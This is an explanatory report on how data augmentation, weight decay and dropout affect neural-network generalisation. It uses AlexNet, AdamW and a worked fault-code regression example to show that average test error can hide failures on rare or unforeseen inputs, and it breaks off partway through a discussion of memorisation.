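# Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout: how they help neural networks generalise, and what they do not guarantee about safety

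## What generalisation means, and why an average can hide a danger

Generalisation is a model's ability to give good answers on data it was not trained on. The models in this report are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. To build a network that diagnoses disease from X-rays, designers collect X-rays with known diagnoses rather than writing the diagnostic rule themselves. A training procedure then adjusts the weights until the network's answers are close to the known ones. A network that does well on these X-rays may still misdiagnose a new patient.

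Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout are standard regularisers, which are changes to training that aim to lower a neural network's error on new data, often by making it fit the training data less closely. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the examples, such as rotated photographs, on the assumption that each copy keeps the label of its original. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units, the small computing elements of the network, at each training step and uses all of them once training is over.

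Engineers tune and judge these methods by average error on inputs like the training data. That is the right measure for many purposes, but anyone deciding whether a system is safe to use needs to know more than the average.

### Training error and test error

Training starts from a loss function, a formula that gives a number for how far the network's output lies from the correct answer. Gradient descent lowers that number in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and then moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, write the step as

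θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where θ is the full list of weights, L the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of all of them, and training usually runs through the whole data set several times.

The training error is the average error on the examples used in training, but people care about the expected error on new examples from the same source. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes this as the error one would see on an infinite stream of further examples. Since nobody has such a stream, engineers hold back some examples, called the test set, and measure the error on those. The weights do not depend on the test set, so the test error is an unbiased estimate of the expected error.

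Test error is also a fairly precise estimate of the true error. For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, the standard deviation of the estimate is at most √(0.25/n) for n test examples. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, 10,000 examples give about 95% confidence that the test error is within one percentage point of the true error. A stricter calculation, valid for finite samples, requires about 15,000.

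The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error on its training data and its expected error on new data from the same source. A network with a training error of 1% and an expected error of 6% has a gap of five percentage points. A small gap does not make a model good, since a model that does equally badly on training and new data has almost no gap. The goal is a low expected error, and the gap matters when it makes up most of that error.

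Every regulariser has a strength that somebody must choose, such as how hard to shrink the weights, what share of the units to drop, or how far to rotate the pictures. Engineers usually train several versions and keep the one with the lowest average error on a separate set of held-back examples, the validation set. Choosing on the test set would make it a less reliable measure of the chosen model, because that model might have done best on those particular examples by luck. Engineers therefore use an average error both to set the strength of the method and to report how well it worked.

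### Overfitting and the bias-variance trade-off

Overfitting means fitting the training data more closely than the source they came from. For example, a polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements that lie roughly along a straight line, but it will usually swing up and down between them. Its training error is zero, but its error at a new point may be large because it has fitted the noise along with the line. Underfitting is the opposite fault. A straight line drawn through measurements that follow a curve, for example, has a large error on training points and new points alike.

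Statisticians describe the two faults in terms of bias and variance. If we collected many training sets and trained a new model on each, bias would be the distance between the models' average prediction and the truth, and variance would be how much their predictions scatter from one training set to the next. For squared error, the expected error on new data is the square of the bias, plus the variance, plus the noise that no model could predict. Rigid models tend to have high bias and low variance, while flexible models tend to have the reverse, and the classical advice was to look for the best point in between. In this picture, a regulariser adds some bias but reduces variance by more.

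The advice needs a correction for modern networks, which often have more weights than training examples. Lavie and colleagues fit polynomials of growing size to noisy samples of a smooth curve. The test error falls, climbs to a peak where the model has as many parameters as there are samples, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that "trade-off" is the wrong word, because a model can have both low bias and low variance. He compared a second-order polynomial, a fifteenth-order one, and a fifteenth-order one with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. Over 100 fits on each of three problems, the penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two at every training set size. It could still use the high powers, but the penalty kept their coefficients small unless larger ones were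 needed to fit the data.

That is a good argument for the right kind of regulariser, but it doesn't guarantee that a given one will help. Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026), in *Regularisation in neural networks*, tested a range of regularisers on ten data sets with two types of network. A penalty term in the loss improved results only on the numerical data sets, and in many cases regularisation made results worse. The "no free lunch" theorem of Wolpert and Macready, cited in Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, gives a reason to expect such uneven results. It says that any learning algorithm generalises better on some distributions of data and worse on others, so choosing a regulariser means making an assumption about the data.

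The bias and variance in the formula are averages over inputs as well as over training sets, and this matters for safety. If a regulariser adds a little bias on average, we cannot tell from the formula whether that bias is spread evenly across inputs or falls almost entirely on a few kinds of input.

### What an ordinary test score assumes

The test error estimates the error in use only if the test examples are drawn independently from the distribution that the system will face. A distribution here means the kinds of input that a source produces and how often it produces each. Training and ordinary test examples come from the training distribution, while the inputs that the system meets in use come from the operating distribution. A hundred X-rays of the same patient are not independent examples, so a test set full of them gives a less reliable estimate than its size suggests. The two distributions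 may also differ, for example if X-rays at the hospital that buys the system differ from those at the hospital that supplied the data. In that case, according to Dive into Deep Learning, we can conclude nothing about generalisation without a further assumption about how the distributions are related.

Such a difference is called a distribution shift. Textbooks sort shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. In label shift, the frequencies of the answers change, as when a disease becomes more common. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes concept shift as a change in the definition of the labels. The University of Pennsylvania's course notes, *Distribution shift*, also list changes in the mix of subgroups.

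For safety, the distinction between rare and unexpected inputs matters more. Rare inputs are of a kind that seldom appears in the training distribution, while unexpected inputs are of a kind that appears in neither the training data nor the test data. For a system trained on X-rays from a general hospital, an infant's X-ray might be rare, while an X-ray showing an implant that came on the market after the data were collected would be unexpected. More X-rays from the same hospital and period would include more infants, eventually enough to measure the system's error on them, but none would show the new implant.

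The border between rare and unexpected inputs depends partly on how much data there is. If a kind of input makes up 0.2% of the source, a random sample of 1,000 inputs misses it completely about one time in seven. That kind is then both rare at the source and unexpected to anyone who has only the sample. Nobody can tell from the sample alone which other kinds are missing, or whether a larger sample would have included them.

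### A classifier whose error rises tenfold without changing

Suppose a classifier looks for fractures on X-rays and is wrong about 0.5% of them at the hospital where its makers trained and tested it. X-rays of infants make up 0.2% of the total there, and the classifier gets every one of them wrong. Those errors account for 0.2 of the 0.5 percentage points. The remaining 0.3 points come from the other 99.8% of X-rays, so the error rate on those is 0.3 ÷ 99.8, or just over 0.3%.

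Now another hospital, with a large children's department, installs the same classifier. There, 5% of the X-rays are of infants. The classifier gets all of these wrong, along with 0.3% of the other 95%, so its overall error rate is about 5.3%.

| Infants' share of X-rays | Errors on infants | Errors on everyone else | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.2% (where tested) | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.50% |
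| 1% | 1.00% | 0.30% | 1.30% |
| 5% | 5.00% | 0.29% | 5.29% |

The network's weights are the same in the second row and the last. The test correctly measured the error at the first hospital. With 10,000 test X-rays, the 95% margin around the 0.5% would be about 0.14 percentage points either way, and a test ten times as large would only have made that estimate more precise. A different shift could have lowered the error, which would fall to 0.3% at a clinic that treats no infants.

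Infants are rare at the first hospital, but testers can still find the problem by checking the errors on them. Their 10,000 X-rays would include about 20 of infants, with about 20 mistakes among them. This check works only if someone thinks to count infants separately and the test data include them. The data include no patients with the new implant, so the error rate on those patients could be 0.3% or 100% without changing the test score.

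### Residual risk

Safety engineers describe this problem in terms of risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place. Electropedia (2013), an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's measures from the residual risk after the user has added theirs, and a decision about actual use depends on the second.

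The guide divides the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the example, exposure is the share of infants among the patients, which is 25 times as high at one hospital as at the other. The event is a wrong reading, which is certain for infants. Whether a wrong reading leads to harm depends on later steps, such as whether a radiologist rechecks every image. Average accuracy combines exposure and the chance of a wrong reading, using the test set's mix of patients, but leaves out the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

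Average test error also leaves out how severe each mistake is. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), Varshney and Alemzadeh object that loss functions measure an abstract distance between predicted and true values, not harm such as loss of life. This can matter even without distribution shift. A second classifier at the first hospital might err on 1% of infants and 1% of everyone else, which would give it twice the test error of the first. Per 100,000 X-rays, the first classifier makes 300 mistakes on other patients and 200 on infants, while the second makes 998 on other patients and 2 on infants. If every mistake does equal harm, the first is the better choice. If a mistake on an infant does more than about three and a half times the harm of another mistake, the second is safer. At a hundred times the harm, the first classifier causes about 17 times as much expected harm as the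 second, despite its better test score.

Expected harm is an average over an unlimited number of cases. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Varshney points out that a deployed system handles only a finite number, so the actual harm may differ from the expected harm. The difference can be large when harms are very rare and very severe. Years may pass without one, but this is weak evidence that the risk is small.

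An argument about residual risk therefore needs, besides the average, an estimate of how often each dangerous kind of failure will occur in use and how bad it will be. Somebody must also accept the risk that remains. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how this works in industries such as nuclear power. The developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. European law has adopted the same idea. *Article 9*, the AI Act's rule on risk management as published online by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, to a level judged acceptable. Providers must also test their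 systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The first fracture classifier would pass a threshold of 1% average error but fail the same threshold applied to infants alone.

This scheme works fairly well for rare inputs, because one can name the hazard and, with enough data, estimate its frequency, but it works badly for unexpected ones. The ISO/IEC guide describes "safe" as protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, and asks designers to look for those that are reasonably foreseeable. The AI Act does likewise, and also requires providers to evaluate further risks revealed by monitoring after the sale. For a kind of input that nobody foresaw, neither the test data nor a lower average error provides a frequency to multiply by a severity.

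## An image classifier that used all three methods: AlexNet, 2012

AlexNet is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, such as leopards and cherries. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe how they built it, and which settings they chose for weight decay, dropout and data augmentation, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They entered a version of it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, an annual image-recognition competition. The contest scored entries by top-5 error, the percentage of test images for which the correct category was not among the five rated most probable. Their entry won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, and a single network had an error of 18.2%.

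The network has eight layers with adjustable weights. The first five are convolutional, so each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below, and the same weights apply at every position in the image. This keeps the number of weights low. The last three are fully connected, so each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. Connecting one layer of 4,096 units to another of the same size takes nearly 17 million weights, and the whole network has about 60 million.

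Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on 1.2 million images, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. Each label supplies about ten bits of information, so the labels together supply about 12 million bits, or one bit for every five weights in the network. The three researchers thought this was too little to learn so many weights without considerable overfitting.

### Weight decay

To shrink the weights, the computer multiplies each of them by a number slightly below one at every step of gradient descent. With η again as the learning rate and λ as the strength of the decay, the step becomes

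θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Weight decay shrinks a weight exponentially towards zero if the weight doesn't affect the loss, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps offsetting the decay.

Adding a penalty to the loss gives the same rule. Suppose we minimise L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights. The gradient of this L2 penalty is λθ, so a step of gradient descent subtracts η∇L(θ) + ηλθ from the weights, as above. Loshchilov and Hutter, in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), trace the multiplying form to Hanson and Pratt in 1988. The analysis of why it lowers error on new data goes back to Krogh and Hertz in 1991.

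AlexNet's rule is slightly more complicated because its makers used momentum, a method in which each step also repeats part of the previous one. For a single weight w, with g as the average gradient over a batch of 128 images, Krizhevsky and colleagues computed

v ← 0.9v − 0.0005ηw − ηg
w ← w + v

The middle term of the first line is the weight decay, with λ = 0.0005. At the starting learning rate of 0.01, it subtracts five millionths of the weight at each step. Momentum repeats 90% of that subtraction in the next step, 81% in the one after, and so on, which adds up to ten times as much. One pass through the training images takes about 9,400 steps, so a weight whose gradient stayed at zero would lose about 37% of its size in the first pass. The researchers later cut the learning rate three times, by a factor of ten each time. Such a weight would lose less than 5% per pass after the first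 cut and about 0.05% after the last, so most of the decay happens early in training.

The decay rate is also the same whether a weight matters to thousands of images or to a dozen. The small model in the next section shows the effect of this.

Krizhevsky and colleagues remark that this small amount of weight decay was important for the network to learn, because it lowered the training error too. They give no figures, but the remark is hard to reconcile with the view of weight decay as a penalty that trades some fit for smaller weights. Minimising the loss with a penalty added cannot give a lower training loss than minimising the training loss alone. The likely explanation is that training stops well short of any minimum, and that decay lets gradient descent get further in the time available.

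Later work also suggests that weight decay does more than favour small weights. Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes, in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, cite a finding by Golatkar and colleagues that in computer vision weight decay matters only at the start of training. If decay helped only by favouring small weights at the end, switching it off halfway should undo the benefit. Researchers who train language models have since taken up the idea that decay mainly changes the course of training.

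### Why AdamW separates the decay from the gradient

Weight decay and an L2 penalty are equivalent under plain gradient descent, but *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that adding momentum breaks this equivalence. AlexNet's update rule includes the decay in the momentum variable v along with the gradient, so strictly speaking AlexNet's makers used an L2 penalty, although they called it weight decay.

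The difference grows with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, m̂, and another of its square, v̂. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with small gradients still move at a useful speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule for Adam with an L2 penalty as

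θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(m̂ₜ + λθₜ) / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is a slight simplification, since in practice the penalty's gradient also enters the two running averages. The trouble is that Adam divides the shrinkage λθ by √v̂ as well. Take two weights of equal size, one with gradients of around 0.1 and the other with gradients of around 0.001. The penalty shrinks the second weight about a hundred times as fast as the first, for no reason that anyone chose.

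Loshchilov and Hutter's remedy, AdamW, takes the decay out of the fraction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηm̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) − ηλθₜ

Both weights now shrink at the same relative rate. The two researchers proved that, in general, no L2 penalty makes an adaptive method such as Adam do this.

Loshchilov and Hutter tested AdamW on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Adam's best results on CIFAR-10 were about the same with an L2 penalty as without one. AdamW reduced the test error by about 15% in relative terms on both sets, which would turn an error of 4% into 3.4%. Part of this improvement came from a better fit to the training data, because AdamW often reached a lower training loss. But AdamW also had a lower test error when they compared runs with similar training loss, so it narrowed the generalisation gap as well.

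AdamW also made weight decay easier to tune. Under plain gradient descent with an L2 penalty, the decay per step is ηλ, the learning rate times the penalty strength, so changing the learning rate also changes the decay. In Loshchilov and Hutter's experiments, the best pairs of settings lay along a diagonal, and changing only one setting could make results worse even where changing both would have improved them. Separating the decay from the learning rate made the two settings much more independent. Longer training runs still needed less decay.

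Researchers are still adjusting the rule. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* describes variants that scale λ in proportion to the learning rate, and reports that these keep the sizes of weights and gradients more stable during training.

### Dropout

To choose which units to switch off for a training example, the computer draws for every unit in a dropout layer a number r that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, in *Dropout* (2014), write the operation as

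ỹ = r ∗ y
z = w · ỹ + b

Here y lists the layer's outputs, r is the mask, a list of zeros and ones, and ∗ means item-by-item multiplication. The result, ỹ, goes to the next layer, where a unit with weights w and constant b receives the input z. A unit whose r is 0 contributes nothing to the answer, and its weights get no gradient from that example. The next example gets a new mask. Krizhevsky and colleagues used p = 0.5 in the first two fully connected layers, which contain most of the network's weights.

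After training, all the units are active, so without a correction the next layer would receive larger inputs than it did in training. Suppose four units send 2, 4, 1 and 3 to a unit above them. Their sum is 10, but with p = 0.5 the unit above received anything from 0 to 10 during training, and 5 on average. Multiplying the outputs by p after training restores that average. Current software usually divides the surviving outputs by p during training instead, and leaves the finished network unchanged.

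A network with n units that can drop out contains 2ⁿ "thinned" networks, one for every possible mask. AlexNet has 8,192 such units, so its number of thinned networks is 2,467 digits long. Training went through the images about 90 times, showing the network roughly 108 million images in total, each with its own mask. Nearly all the thinned networks were therefore never used in a training step. They can still make sensible predictions because they share weights with the ones that were used.

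Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models usually lowers the error, but training many large networks takes too much computation. Dropout approximates this average with much less computation, because the full network with its outputs scaled by p behaves roughly like an average over all the thinned ones. Srivastava and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each test image they drew k random masks, ran the thinned networks and averaged the predictions. They needed about 50 masks to match the error of the scaled network. With more masks the average did slightly better, but by less than one standard deviation.

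For a linear model one can work out what dropout does exactly. Take a single input x with weight w and a correct answer y. The mask r has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the expected squared error is

E[(y − rxw)²] = (y − pxw)² + p(1 − p)x²w²

The last term is an L2 penalty on w that grows with the size of the input. So in a linear model, dropout is a form of weight decay that penalises weights more when their inputs are larger. Srivastava and colleagues derive the same result for many inputs, but say it is not obvious how to find an equivalent penalty for deep networks.

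Srivastava and colleagues argue that dropout helps deep networks by preventing "co-adaptation". In ordinary training, one unit's weights can settle at values that are useful only because another unit cancels its errors. Such arrangements fit the training data but tend to fail on new data. Dropout removes units at random during training, so each one has to be useful alongside many different combinations of the others. As evidence, Srivastava and colleagues show the patterns that individual units respond to in two networks trained to reproduce images of digits. Many of the patterns are recognisable strokes, edges and spots in the network trained with dropout, but they look meaningless individually in the one trained without it. This suggests that dropout breaks up co-adaptation. It is weaker evidence that doing so lowers the error, because the two networks reconstructed new images about equally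 well.

There is much better evidence that dropout lowered the error of classifiers at the time. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same network on MNIST with several regularisers, tuning the strength of each on a validation set. With an L2 penalty alone, the test error was 1.62%, and adding dropout lowered it to 1.25%. The best combination, at 1.05%, was dropout with a cap on the total size of each unit's incoming weights. The cap without dropout gave 1.35%, so it accounts for a good part of the improvement. Dropout produced a larger gain on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, where using it in every layer reduced the error from 43.48% to 37.20%.

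The gain from dropout also depends on the amount of data. On random subsets of MNIST with 100 or 500 digits, dropout did not help, because the network could memorise so few examples despite the noise. The benefit grew with more data, then shrank again as overfitting became less of a problem. Dropout also slows training. It roughly doubled the number of steps AlexNet needed, and Srivastava and colleagues reported that training usually takes two to three times as long with dropout.

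### Data augmentation

Krizhevsky and colleagues stored each photograph at 256 × 256 pixels but trained the network on random patches of 224 × 224, half of them mirrored left to right. They counted 2,048 versions of each image, from 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions and two orientations. These versions are much more alike than 2,048 separate photographs would be. Ordinary processors prepared them while the graphics processors trained the network on the previous batch, so they added no training time.

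They also changed the colours. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the three directions along which the red, green and blue values of the training pixels vary together, and how much they vary along each. Each time an image was used, they shifted all its pixels by a random amount along each direction, with larger shifts along directions with more variation. This was meant to imitate changes in the brightness and colour of the light, which do not change what the object is.

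All this alters what the training procedure minimises. Without augmentation, it is the average loss over n examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ. With augmentation, it is

(1/n) Σᵢ Eₜ[ℓ(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)]

where f is the network, ℓ the loss on one example, t a random transformation such as a crop with a colour shift, and Eₜ the average over all such transformations. Nobody computes that average in full. The computer draws one transformation each time an example comes up, and over many passes the steps follow the average.

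Data augmentation is also related to weight decay. Opperman and colleagues cite Bishop's argument that training on noisy data can be equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss. In a linear model, for example, adding random noise with mean zero and variance σ² to the input x changes the expected squared error to (y − wx)² + σ²w², which is the ordinary error plus an L2 penalty on w. Crops and reflections differ from random noise because they add knowledge about photographs that no uniform penalty on the weights contains.

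That knowledge can be wrong. The formula pairs the altered image t(xᵢ) with the old label yᵢ, which is correct only if the transformation preserves the label. A mirrored leopard is still a leopard, but a 6 turned upside down is a 9. A colour shift is harmless for recognising a car but could be harmful for telling ripe fruit from unripe. AlexNet's crops keep about 77% of the picture, so they will sometimes cut off a small object near the edge. When the old label is no longer correct, augmentation trains the network to give wrong answers, and more augmentation makes the problem worse. The designers have to judge which transformations preserve the label for the kinds of image they know about.

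Later methods relax the assumption or automate the choice of transformations. Mixup blends two random training examples and their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label "70% cat, 30% truck". A camera would not produce such a picture, so Opperman and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that these blends keep to the original data distribution. Mixup replaces the assumption that labels survive with the assumption that answers should change in a straight line between examples.

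Other researchers let a second learning system choose the transformations. AutoAugment, for example, uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward, to decide which transformations to apply and how strongly. The reward is accuracy on held-back images. Designers no longer have to guess, but the search favours any transformation that raises average accuracy, even one that makes labels wrong in a few categories.

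### How much each method gained in AlexNet

On the test set of the 2010 contest, where the labels were public, a single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0%. Its top-1 error, which counts only the network's first choice, was 37.5%. The best published results until then were 25.7% and 45.7%. Krizhevsky and colleagues report how much some of their design choices contributed, in percentage points:

| Design choice | Reduction in top-1 error | Reduction in top-5 error |
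|---|---|---|
| Larger network, spread over two processors | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging predictions over ten patches of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Rescaling unit outputs relative to their neighbours | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Random colour shifts | over 1 | no figure |
| Overlapping regions when summarising a layer | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random crops and reflections in training | no figure | no figure |
| Dropout | no figure | no figure |
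| Weight decay | no figure | no figure |

The researchers give a figure for the effect of only one of these training methods, the colour shifts. The ten-patch average uses the same kind of crops and reflections, but on the finished network. The researchers say that the network overfitted substantially without random crops in training or without dropout, and that without the crops they would have had to use a much smaller network. An important part of the gain was therefore indirect, because regularisation made it possible to train a network of this size on this amount of data. The three methods do not account for the whole improvement of 8.2 points in top-1 error, and the published figures do not show how much each factor contributed.

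The figures are also averages over all 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky and colleagues do not break down the error by category, which was normal for a contest decided by a single number. The colour shifts may have increased the error for a few categories, perhaps those that people recognise by colour, even if the average fell.

### Where the three methods stand in 2026

All three methods are still commonly used for image classifiers. Opperman and colleagues, in their January 2026 survey, describe data augmentation as a common way to improve generalisation and penalties on the weights as among the most common. There are now many more alternatives, including generating new training images with another neural network, and batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of units using their average and spread over the current batch.

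The survey's experiments are a useful check on the habit of adding regularisers without testing them. Opperman and colleagues trained each network 15 times with and 15 times without a given regulariser. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of a category's members that the network finds with the share of its claims that are right, and which reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. These are the average scores on the five image data sets:

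| Data set | No regulariser | Dropout | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of ball | 0.224 | 0.099 | 0.176 |
| Bean leaf diseases | 0.561 | 0.470 | 0.564 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.477 | 0.741 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.810 | 0.644 | 0.793 |
| Brands of shoe | 0.518 | 0.516 | 0.368 |

Dropout did not raise the average score on any of the five data sets, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered it by more than a third. Srivastava and colleagues had reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 15.60% to 12.61% by adding dropout to every layer. Both results can be right, because the researchers set up their networks differently. Opperman and colleagues tuned the strength of the dropout, but used the same size, learning rate, momentum and training time for every network on that data set, with or without a regulariser.

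Srivastava and colleagues advise changing nearly all of these settings. If n units are best without dropout, they recommend at least n/p with it, so twice as many when p is 0.5. They also recommend a learning rate 10 to 100 times as high and a momentum of 0.95 to 0.99. The 2026 experiment on CIFAR-10 used a momentum of 0.098. The experiment therefore fairly tests adding dropout to a finished design, which people do, but not how well dropout can work in a network designed for it.

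Rotation can lower a network's score even when it preserves the label. Opperman and colleagues rotated pictures by any angle up to 180 degrees, using only image sets in which rotation doesn't change the label, and the score for shoes fell from 0.518 to 0.368. A plausible reason is that the test photographs mostly show shoes the right way up, so the network had to fit many orientations that weren't in the test. The whole data set also had only 824 photographs. For augmentation to help, the altered images must keep their labels and also resemble the inputs that the network will be given.

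These networks were small, with two to five convolutional layers. Even without any regulariser, the one for CIFAR-10 did clearly worse than Srivastava and colleagues' network of 2014, so the results are weak evidence about large image models. Results differed on numerical data, where dropout, for instance, raised the score for predicting the stage of liver cirrhosis from 0.911 to 0.925. Of the nine techniques compared, only batch normalisation helped on some data sets without making results significantly worse on any.

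## A model small enough to solve by hand: common, rare and unseen features

A linear regression model predicts a number by adding up the weights of the features present in the input. If every example has exactly one feature, we can work out by hand how each of the three methods changes a feature's weight from little more than how often it appears.

Suppose a chemical plant has logged 10,000 faults, each under a single fault code, along with the rise in pressure that followed. The model has one weight per code and predicts that a fault will raise the pressure by its code's weight. Stuck valves appear 5,000 times in the log, and blocked vents appear twice. The other 4,998 entries are minor faults. A third code, for a cracked seal, has never appeared. Stuck valves and blocked vents both raise the pressure by 10 bar on average. Without a regulariser, the model would learn the average rise recorded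 for each code, which is roughly 10 bar for both valves and vents.

### What weight decay does to a rare feature

Take a code that appears k times among n entries, with an average recorded rise of a. The part of the training loss that depends on its weight w is

(k/n) · ½(w − a)² + (λ/2)w²

The first term is the code's share of the average squared error, halved for convenience. The second is weight decay, written as an L2 penalty. The sum is smallest where its slope, (k/n)(w − a) + λw, equals zero, which gives

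w = a · k/(k + nλ)

The weight therefore keeps a fraction k/(k + nλ) of its unregularised value. With λ = 0.001, nλ is 10, so the valve's weight keeps 5,000/5,010 of its value, or 99.8%, and the vent's keeps 2/12, or 17%. Decay shrinks the vent's weight far more because only two entries counteract it, compared with 5,000 for the valve. The model predicts a rise of 9.98 bar for a stuck valve and 1.67 bar for a blocked vent, so an alarm that goes off at a predicted rise of 4 bar would never go off for a blocked vent.

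Some shrinkage is sensible, because an average of two readings is unreliable. Let a now stand for the true rise, and suppose single readings scatter around it with variance σ². The expected squared error for a code is then lowest when nλ = σ²/a². This value doesn't depend on k, so one λ suits both common and rare codes if their effects are about equally large.

Weight decay causes trouble when a rare feature has an unusually large effect. Suppose the log also contains 1,666 minor codes that appear three times each and raise the pressure by only 0.3 bar, and the readings have a variance of 1. The best nλ for the minor codes is about 11, so λ = 0.001 is nearly ideal for them. The best nλ for the blocked vent is 0.01, a thousandth of the value that λ = 0.001 gives. On new faults with the same frequencies, weight decay reduces the average squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, from 0.167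 to 0.050, but the error on blocked vents rises from 0.5 to 69.5. Tuning λ more finely would not fix this, because the average error is lowest at a λ of about 0.0008, where weight decay still shrinks the vent's weight to 20% of its value and the alarm does not sound.

### Dropout and copied examples

Here dropout switches off input features instead of units inside a network. In the version that current software uses, the model outputs w/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so the expected squared error for a code is

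p(a − w/p)² + (1 − p)a²

The second term doesn't depend on w, and the first is zero at w = pa. For every code in the log, the model therefore learns p times the code's value, however often the code appears. With p = 0.5, it predicts 5 bar for both valves and vents.

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, describe dropout in linear regression as adding an L2 penalty after scaling each feature to the same total size over the training data. A rare feature has a small total before scaling, so its penalty and the evidence for it are smaller by the same proportion.

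Dropout can even favour rare features in logistic regression, a model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no answer. If qᵢ is the predicted probability for example i, and xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in that example, Wager and colleagues' approximate penalty on the weight wⱼ is proportional to

Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) xᵢⱼ² wⱼ²

Examples without the feature add nothing to this sum, and examples with a confident prediction add little, because q(1 − q) approaches zero as q approaches 0 or 1. A rare feature can therefore have a large weight with little penalty if the model is confident whenever that feature is present.

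Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 rare features, each present in 4% of examples, and 1,000 features that were always present. Only the rare features carried useful information. All features were scaled to the same expected size to rule out scaling as the source of any advantage. With 75 training examples, dropout reached an accuracy of 0.73 on test examples that contained useful features, compared with 0.66 for a tuned L2 penalty. The difference was much smaller over all test examples, at 0.55 compared with 0.53. Dropout has this advantage only when the rare feature occurs together with others that support the same answer, so it would presumably not help with a rare warning sign that contradicts the usual signs.

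The effect of data augmentation depends on which examples the engineers copy. If every log entry appears twenty times, both k and n grow by a factor of 20, and the vent's weight still keeps 17%. A log with twenty times as many real entries would give the same result, unless the engineers also lowered λ. If only the two vent entries appear twenty times, k rises to 40 and n to 10,038, so the weight keeps about 80%. The copies add no new measurements, so the model also fits any error in those two readings more closely.

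| Fault | Entries | Weight decay | Dropout, p = 0.5 | Weight decay, all entries 20 times | Weight decay, vent entries 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck valve | 5,000 | 99.8% | 50% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Blocked vent | 2 | 17% | 50% | 17% | 80% |
| Cracked seal | 0 | weight of zero | starting weight | weight of zero | weight of zero |

None of the entries affects the cracked seal's weight. Weight decay shrinks it to zero, while dropout leaves it at its starting value, usually a small random number. Either way, the model predicts almost no rise in pressure, just as it would for a harmless fault. Augmentation could help only if it turned existing entries into realistic cracked-seal entries with the right rise in pressure, which would require the engineers to know already what a cracked seal does.

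### Why accuracy on rare cases can require memorisation

If a code appears only once, the model can learn it only by memorising that entry. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a classifier often has to do the same. He measures how far a training procedure memorises the label yᵢ of an example xᵢ as

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained with example i] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained without it]

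where h is the trained model and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. A value near 1 means that the model gets the label right only if that very example was in the training data.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. In a long-tailed distribution, many of these subpopulations are rare but together make up a good part of the data. A sample of n examples will then contain many that are the only one from their subpopulation. Some are outliers that will hardly ever recur, and memorising them gains almost nothing. Others come from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n, and memorising these improves accuracy on later examples from the same subpopulation. A single example isn't enough to tell which type it is, so a learner that doesn't memorise outliers also misses useful rare cases.

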